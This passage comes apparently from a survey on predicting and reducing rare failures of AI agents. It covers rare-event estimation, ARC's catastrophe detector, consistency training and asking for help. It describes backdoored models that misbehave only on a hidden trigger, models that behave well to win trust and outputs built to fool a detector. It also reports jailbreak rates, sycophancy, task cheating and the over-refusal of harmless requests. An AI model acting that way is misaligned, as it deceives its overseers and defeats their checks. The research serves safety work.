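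Chen and colleagues applied this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. The models' explanations often led observers to wrong predictions, and explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions. These models are old, but the result is still a good reason not to judge a new model's explanations by how convincing they are. The test also needs cases that change details the explanation doesn't mention. An observer might correctly predict what the agent would do with a refundable ticket but not know what it would do with a forged one.

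### Short tasks and long ones

The Princeton tests stop an agent after ten minutes on a GAIA task and after five minutes on τ-bench. Agents now also do work that would take a person many hours, and the reliability scores don't measure whether an agent would drift from its goal or copy its own mistakes during such work. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do, and they list reliability over sessions of several hours or days as future research.

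These metrics would be harder to apply to longer tasks. Running every task five times becomes expensive when each run lasts a day. Scoring each run only as a success or failure leaves out most of what happened, since an agent that finishes nine tenths of a project and one that deletes it both count as failures. The timing of the forecast also matters more. A user can discard a bad answer that took five minutes, but a low confidence rating at the end of a day's work may arrive after the agent has changed a database or sent emails. For long runs, an operator would want the agent or a second model to keep updating its forecast while there is still time to intervene.

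## Estimating the probability of rare behaviour

Testing reveals little about failures much rarer than one in the number of tests. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were 3/*n* or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

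If an agent passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The results are therefore compatible with about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. Ten thousand small variations on a hundred prompts may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests.

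Below this limit, sampling can't distinguish between very different risks. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ both lead to zero failures in almost any test. The difference could matter a great deal if a distribution shift makes the failure more common. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

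### Extrapolating from near-failures

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was bad. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. For example, a model that almost always refuses a request for chlorine gas instructions might still comply one time in a thousand, which would give the request an elicitation probability of 0.001.

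Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. To forecast it for large *n*, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern called a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. This is equivalent to

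$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, the natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is as follows.

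| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The worst query isn't the only source of risk. If a model answers *n* queries once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

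$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the probability that at least one of them does so is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is particularly dangerous.

The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

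The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

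Forecasts did better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword for the substance. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when it would exceed 0.5.

They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. The errors were again small, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

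All these forecasts cover at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test the forecasts on queries from a different distribution. Attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and users find new uses for a more capable model, so a forecast based on earlier queries could miss both changes.

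The method also assumes that the worst failures lie at the far end of a continuous range, so that milder cases can be used to estimate how fast the risk grows. A model that begins to misbehave only in 2032 would violate this assumption. Its elicitation probability might be practically zero for every query before then, and the ten highest scores would give no sign of the problem.

### Making rare answers more common

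Sometimes a tester has one particular prompt and wants to know how often the model would give a harmful answer to it. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is harmful}]\right]$$

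Suppose the original model gives one specific harmful answer once in a million times, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each time the altered model gives the answer, it counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of an event. Averaging over all the samples gives one in a million again, but the estimate now needs only a few dozen samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered model by shifting the original's internal activity in a harmful direction. It then moves the altered model closer to the original, because extreme differences between the two models' output probabilities make the estimate erratic.

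*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which changes the weights instead, warns that the altered model may miss some of the ways the original could fail. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million responses and another kind nine times in a million. If the altered model almost never gives the second kind, a tester will probably report a rate of one in a million, a tenth of the true figure, and won't be able to detect the mistake from the samples.

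*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the original model. The method generates many answers in parallel and shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In methods of this type, if the program splits one partial answer into ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of the original's weight.

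These methods still have to produce examples of the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and immediately estimate that string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

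### A catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's group, hopes to do the same for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how such estimates could help to make a model safe:

1. Developers build a catastrophe detector *C*, which reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a group of GPT-5 instances that investigate each output together.
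2. They search for a distribution *D* of inputs on which the model *M* is as likely as possible to cause a catastrophe.
3. At the same time, they train *M* to make catastrophes on *D* as unlikely as possible.

The search and the training both require an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big]$$

which is the probability that *M* produces a catastrophic output when it receives a random input from *D*. As the training succeeds, this probability falls, and sampling soon becomes too slow to measure it.

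To illustrate how understanding could help, ARC describes a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands the structure of *M*, *C* and *D* can see that the conditions are independent and multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million runs, while estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

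The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden goal made all three hold together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation of a network therefore has to describe correctly how its parts interact, which is probably the hardest thing to get right.

ARC expects an algorithm, rather than people, to use these explanations. An explanation might be written in a formal language and be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Most interpretability research instead looks for partial explanations that people can understand.

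### The matching sampling principle

ARC's research follows from a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, for any type of network there is an algorithm that can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in about the same time. The algorithm receives the network's weights and a suitable explanation of them, and deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

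In symbols, *M_θ* is a network with weights *θ*, which here includes the catastrophe detector. It receives a context *c* and a random input *x*. The estimator 𝔾 receives the weights, an explanation *π*, the context and a tolerance *ε*. The principle states that for every network design there is an estimator 𝔾, and for every *θ* an explanation *π* at most a constant multiple as long as *θ*, such that for every *ε*

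$$\text{Time}(\mathbb{G}) \le O\!\left(\frac{\text{Time}(M_\theta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

and 𝔾 is mechanistic. *O* means "at most a constant multiple of".

The principle requires 𝔾 to match the accuracy of sampling in the same amount of time. If *ε* is 0.01, a sampler runs the network 1/*ε*² = 10,000 times, and its average squared error is the variance of the output divided by 10,000.

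Without the context, *π* could contain the network's average output and 𝔾 could copy it. With a randomly chosen context, *π* can't be tailored to the question 𝔾 has to answer, and it is too short to list the answers to all possible questions.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that 𝔾 should find the reason for the average output. Without this requirement, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle. Suppose 𝔾 has an explanation that suggests an average output of 0, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and 𝔾 needs that explanation to give the right answer.

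ARC argues that this approach should be able to compete with sampling. Take a circuit with 100 input bits that ought to output 1 50% of the time but does so only 49% of the time. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, something must explain it. Several parts of the circuit might use the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and *π* can identify this. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and the output might be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, *π* specifies which bits matter, and 𝔾 checks all 1,024 combinations.

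Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million and *ε* is 0.01, the second formula allows a typical error of 10 in a million. An estimator that always answered "zero" would meet this standard. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every possible network will do far better on highly structured networks, and that trained networks are highly structured. The safety argument depends on the estimator doing far better than sampling on trained networks, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

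### Finding the explanation during training

The principle says that an explanation exists, but developers also have to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm *T* turns a random seed *s* into weights *T*(*s*). An explaining algorithm *E* gets the same seed, follows the training as it happens and builds up an explanation *E*(*s*), taking at most a constant multiple of the time that *T* takes. The estimator then has to satisfy the same accuracy limit on average over seeds as well as contexts:

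$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\text{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big]$$

The idea is that training builds structure into the network in small steps, and *E* can record each step as it happens instead of discovering the result afterwards. If *E* takes as long as *T*, running both doubles the compute needed for training. ARC considers this a small burden for avoiding catastrophe, though the constant multiple could be much larger than two.

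### Rare outputs of small language models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton ran ARC's first experiments on rare outputs, using language models with one, two or four layers. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random text of a specified type, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of text, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

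Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another, closer to ARC's ideas, split the internal activity just before the output into two parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns *n* real cases into *n*² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs could provide over four billion. This method performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. A reply in the forum exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls this a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's agenda.

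The ranking may have depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Their score couldn't handle zeros, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a score that works without this adjustment. It also tested a new method on the same models. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, so a probability of one in a million can become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. At each step, the method keeps the examples of internal activity that are closest to producing the token and makes new variations of them.

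The new method was usually the most accurate when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. ARC's method of recombining two parts tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities and did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, so someone checking for catastrophes might well prefer it. The new method relies on an approximate description of the model's usual internal activity, and it sometimes gives estimates that are far too low when that description is wrong.

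### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, then applies a simple function to every number in the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study untrained networks with random weights. Given a network's weights, they estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

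The average output of a single ReLU can be calculated without sampling. If its input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating it by sampling would take about 3,400 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

In a full network, the numbers in later layers no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. Wu and colleagues describe their distribution with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means, variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution differs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, approximates how each layer changes them, and returns the mean of the output. Tracking more cumulants improves the estimate in wide networks but takes longer.

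For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a typical error of *ε*. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only *n*/*ε*² if the required error is small enough, so its advantage over sampling grows with width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and uses polynomials in place of ReLU.

In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In practice, some steps that need little arithmetic take most of the running time, though Wu and colleagues expect better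 software to fix this.

They also tested rare events by making the last hidden layer output only whether each number exceeded 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would include no such event 99% of the time. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

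ARC has applied related methods to problems outside neural networks. For example, it estimates the chance that a random direction in space lies on the right side of every one of *k* random planes. Each plane gives a 1 if the direction is on its right side and a 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the direction satisfies every condition, as in the detector with three conditions. The algorithm takes one plane at a time and approximates the product so far with a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. The same approach works for other averages of random products, including the chance that random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

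The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd have since launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites others to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Entrants may use any method to estimate the average output of networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. ARC's method began to perform poorly at about that depth. The prizes total at least $100,000.

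### The distance to trained language models

A random network hasn't been trained, so it can't have learned dangerous behaviour. The cumulant method works because random weights make most high-order cumulants small, but training can make them large. By late 2025, ARC had made progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights had been trained, but it hadn't solved the problem.

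Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random remainder. They expect that finding the structured part will require a record of training. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

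Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights but are still challenging test cases. GPT-3 has over 100 million times as many weights as the largest of them.

Some of the facts a language model learns may have no explanation in the network's deeper structure. For example, a model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack" simply because the pattern is common in its training text. An algorithm that tries to explain every such fact will waste computation, but one that accepts too many without explanation might also accept the behaviour that makes a model dangerous. ARC's answer is that an explanation may assert a fact without deriving it if training selected that fact, since the explaining algorithm could observe the selection. This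 answers the objection in principle, but ARC has not yet shown that an algorithm can distinguish the facts that need explaining from those that don't in a real model.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who has written at length about such obstacles, thinks the full plan has close to zero chance of working. He says ARC's own researchers usually give the ambitious version a 10–20% chance. Christiano still expects ARC to overcome the obstacles Matolcsi describes.

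### Which inputs, and what counts as a catastrophe

Every estimate of this kind needs a distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues use a normal distribution, which has an exact formula, but nobody has a formula for what people will ask a language model. Michael Winer, one of the researchers on that project, argues that samples of real inputs are good enough. He reasons that real inputs haven't been shaped to deceive the model's testers, as the model itself may have been during training. This argument is less convincing for agents, whose inputs increasingly come from other models.

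Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive. Then even a model that misbehaves only on a special signal would have some chance of misbehaving. But that chance could be extremely small. The signal might be the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A random guess would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. An estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero, and developers would have to treat the difference as important.

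A wide distribution also contains many strange inputs on which a harmless model might do something bad by accident. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe strict enough that no model could meet it by accident. No such definition exists yet. They point out that another model's output can serve as a formal definition. For example, code could count as faulty if GPT-4 classifies it as buggy. Estimating the probability would then require explaining the judging model as well as the original one, which is much more work than explaining the original alone if the judge is a group of GPT-5 instances.

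A model more capable than the detector could also learn to produce catastrophic outputs that look safe. ARC acknowledges this and hopes to catch such outputs by checking whether the network produced them for its usual reasons. But unusual reasons are often harmless, such as when an honest model encounters a new situation. And a model that had always behaved well only to gain trust would be acting for its usual reasons until it stopped behaving well.

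### Single outputs and long runs

Most of these results concern a single output. Wu and Hilton studied one token at temperature zero, a setting they call unrealistic because a developer worried about one token could just block it. They are concerned about dangers from long stretches of text or from plans that an agent carries out in the world.

Rare outcomes of long tasks are difficult to estimate, even with sampling. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed splitting an agent's task into milestones and combining the success rates for each, which makes a rare success easier to estimate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) found that this method makes the estimates less variable but introduces bias. A chain of mistakes that depend on one another could cause this bias, because simply multiplying the rates treats the stages as independent.

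ARC expects mechanistic estimates to be much harder for random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, than for multilayer perceptrons, because repeated use of the same weights allows far more complicated structure to arise. An agent also uses the same weights for every token and reads its own earlier output. It reads files, search results and messages from people too, so a mechanistic estimate for a whole rollout would need to describe how all of these depend on what the agent does.

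## Methods that reduce unpredictability

Some sources of unpredictability have fairly direct remedies. Batch-invariant software removes rounding differences caused by changes in batch size, and averaging several answers cancels some of the variation between runs. Training a model on situations its own actions lead to teaches it to recover from mistakes, and capping its internal activity can keep its character stable. Other methods change how developers train a model, when it hands a task over to a person, how long it works without a check, or what it can learn about an action's consequences before taking it.

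### Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes

A model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user mentions preferring it, which is called sycophancy. It may also refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. Someone who has seen only the model's response to the plain request will mispredict its response to the altered one. Consistency training is meant to make the two responses the same.

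Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. The first, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, has three steps:

1. The developers pair each plain prompt with a "wrapped" one that adds an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A".
2. The model answers the plain prompt.
3. The developers fine-tune the model to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt.

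The second version penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, over the final tokens they share. Both versions use fresh data from the model itself, so developers don't have to rewrite a set of model answers whenever their policy changes.

The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge. The first version was much more effective against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share that got past Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety training from 67.8% to 2.9%.

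The first kind of training stopped more jailbreaks than the second, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Averaged over two sets of jailbreaks, 5.7% succeeded after the first kind and 38.1% after the second. After the first kind, the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 88.3% after the second. The test included fewer than 200 of these requests. Ordinary users rarely write anything like them, so the increase in refusals is probably smaller in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

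Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt, good or bad. For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers therefore kept only examples where the model had refused the plain request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The most effective methods reduced cheating on tasks in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. But all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, and reduced it in only 12–42% of runs.

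One of the seven methods samples three answers, picks the one the model is most confident in, and trains the model on it. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic. If the model is always more confident in those, the method picks a sycophantic answer 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. If the model is always less confident in them, the method picks one 0.4³ = 6% of the time. In both cases the answers become more uniform and a forecaster would do better, but in the first case the model also becomes more sycophantic.

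Africa and Mani prove a general version of this, but their experiments suggest that selection is only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers without selection accounted for much of the drop in the less stable kinds of misbehaviour. The different starting models may also explain why Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training reduced sycophancy.

People also have to decide which changes to a prompt are irrelevant. A user's guess at the answer shouldn't affect a model's reply, but a user's warning that the question contains a misprint should. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) suggests that models learn to follow cues less without learning which ones they should follow.

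Researchers have begun to use consistency training on changes that build up during a conversation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies it to conversations in which users try to frustrate a model over several turns, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work that used it to reduce drift in a model's character. An agent's record changes in far more ways over a day's work, so nobody can pair every version of it with a plain one.

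### Penalising an agent for being hard to follow

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an agent for results and gives it no reason to reach them in a way that others can anticipate. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add such a reason for robots and simulated cars. Their agent learns a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

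$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\right] - k\,\bar{h}^{\pi}$$

The first term is the usual total reward, discounted by γ < 1 so that later rewards count for less. The second term penalizes the entropy rate *h̄*, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible next states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit if a robot is equally likely to go left or right, 0.47 bits if it goes left 90% of the time, and 0 if it always goes left. The entropy rate is the average entropy per step over a very long run, for an observer who knows what has happened so far.

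The entropy of the next state depends on the policy, which keeps changing during training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the uncertainty of an action's result, which depends only on the current state and action. They prove that some deterministic policy minimises the substitute, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. The agent estimates the substitute by training a second network to predict the next state and measuring the prediction error.

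On a simulated highway, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. At the highest setting of *k*, average speed fell from 5.6 to 5.1 and the entropy rate from −0.88 to −1.51. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as position.) Given how the researchers calculate the entropy rate, its drop means the typical squared error in predicting the next state nearly halved. The agents earned less reward per step but more in total because their runs lasted longer.

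The penalty was less helpful at a roundabout. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, so agents drove through it at a constant high speed to leave it quickly. One strongly penalised agent averaged a reward of about 18, compared with more than 22 for the ordinary version, though results varied widely. Its driving was easier to predict but apparently no safer.

The method also assumes that errors in predicting the next state follow a normal distribution, which is a poor description of a car that will turn either left or right but never go straight. Since the penalty covers uncertainty in the surroundings, an agent with enough power might reduce the penalty by restricting what people can do. The experiments involved simple control tasks, so they give little indication of how such a penalty would affect a language-model agent.

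### Matching longer stretches of text

A language model is trained on correct text, but when it is used, it continues text it has written itself, including any mistakes. Those mistakes can lead it into situations that its training didn't cover. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) proposes energy-based fine-tuning, which evaluates short continuations that the model has written itself.

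For each passage *c* in the training data, the model writes several continuations of eight tokens. A frozen copy of the original model reads each of them, and the program records the copy's internal activity φ, which captures features such as meaning and structure. It also records φ for the real continuation. Training then reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}[\varphi(c,\hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[\varphi(c,y)]\,\big\|^2\right]$$

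where *ŷ* is the model's continuation and *y* the real one. The two averages match if the model's continuations have the same features as real ones on average. In practice, the program rewards a continuation for resembling the real one and penalises it for resembling the model's other attempts, which stops the model from writing the same thing every time.

The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that used a reward for programs that pass tests. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The third column gives the loss for predicting the next token of real text, and the fourth gives the average mismatch in features.

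| Training | Problems solved | Next-token loss | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at programming but a worse match for real text. Energy-based fine-tuning improved both, and its advantage in matching features was larger on continuations much longer than the eight tokens used in training.

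The Kempner Institute's *Deeper Learning* blog says the method corrects the error amplification that ordinary training causes. The experiments support this only indirectly. Jelassi and colleagues note that the measured mismatch would grow with length even for a perfect model, because longer texts vary more. They didn't measure whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely, or whether repeated runs agree more often. A model that matched the variety of human text perfectly would still be hard to predict on any single run.

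The method needs real text to imitate, and each training step takes longer than in ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to write continuations. The researchers tested models with up to 7 billion weights. An agent's run can be many thousands of times longer than eight tokens, so it is unclear how much the method would help with long tasks.

### Stopping or asking for help

If an agent asks for help when it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar, as Plaut proposes, forecasters only have to predict that it will ask, not what it would do on its own.

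Recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult. Plaut and his collaborators tested this with the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin. At each step, the agent could continue or ask a mentor to take over for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, perhaps because a small coin in a new place hardly changes the image.

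Two simple rules worked best, though only moderately well. Under the first, the agent asks for help when its most probable action has a low probability. Under the second, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step. At 1% per step, the agent has asked in 39% of runs by step 50 and in 87% by step 200, so it mostly gets help when it has been stuck for a long time. This works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, but help would often come too late if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous.

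The probability a language model gives its chosen answer is a similar signal. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, Plaut and his collaborators found that this probability was badly calibrated in models trained for chat but still tended to be higher for correct answers. It also separated right from wrong answers better in more capable models. An operator could therefore use past records to choose a threshold below which the model must ask.

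For agents that use tools, the researchers added a prompt with an instruction to stop if the agent couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. Twelve models attempted 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. The prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A shorter prompt, which only mentioned that the agent could stop, raised safety by 0.17.

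This improvement is easy to achieve, but it isn't clear that stopping caused it. The researchers haven't yet compared it with a prompt that asks for caution without offering the option to stop. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent could avoid asking for help. He sees deferral as part of training an agent to be unsure of its goal, and doesn't expect deferral to catch an agent that already has a bad goal.

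### What a helper can guarantee

Learning by trial and error can't be safe if some mistakes are permanent. If one action leads to a good state forever and another leads to a bad state forever, an agent can't find out which is which without risking the bad one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can solve this problem by asking a mentor for help. Over a run of *T* steps, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than *T*. The agent therefore performs almost as well as the mentor in the long run and asks less and less often.

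If the number of questions grew as the square root of *T*, for example, an agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps (1% of steps) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). If an agent takes 1,000 steps an hour and a person takes three minutes to answer each question, one person could supervise two agents at the 1% rate and 20 at the 0.1% rate. The theorem guarantees that the rate eventually falls, but the agent may first have to ask more questions than anyone has time to answer.

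The theorem also assumes that a mentor is always available and that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. It further assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This last assumption fails when a small difference matters a lot, as when two files have almost the same name but only one has a backup. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) allows the mentor to be imperfect, but the agent then inherits the mentor's mistakes.

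If nobody is available, the agent can fall back on an action known to be safe, such as doing nothing. Plaut describes a second theorem for this case, in which the agent always takes the safe action in very unfamiliar situations. In situations fairly close to its training, it acts unless it has learned that acting there goes badly. Its losses compared with the best possible policy again grow more slowly than *T*. But the theorem assumes that danger increases gradually with unfamiliarity, and that each new situation arises independently of what the agent did before. The second assumption rarely holds for an agent whose actions determine what it sees next.

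### Shorter runs and checkpoints

Operators can also restrict the actions an agent can take and let it plan only over short periods, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This makes large and complicated failures less likely, but it rules out much of the work that makes agents useful.

Dividing a task into shorter ones helps if someone checks each part and the agent can go back when a check fails. Division alone doesn't help. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, whether the steps form one task or ten tasks in a row.

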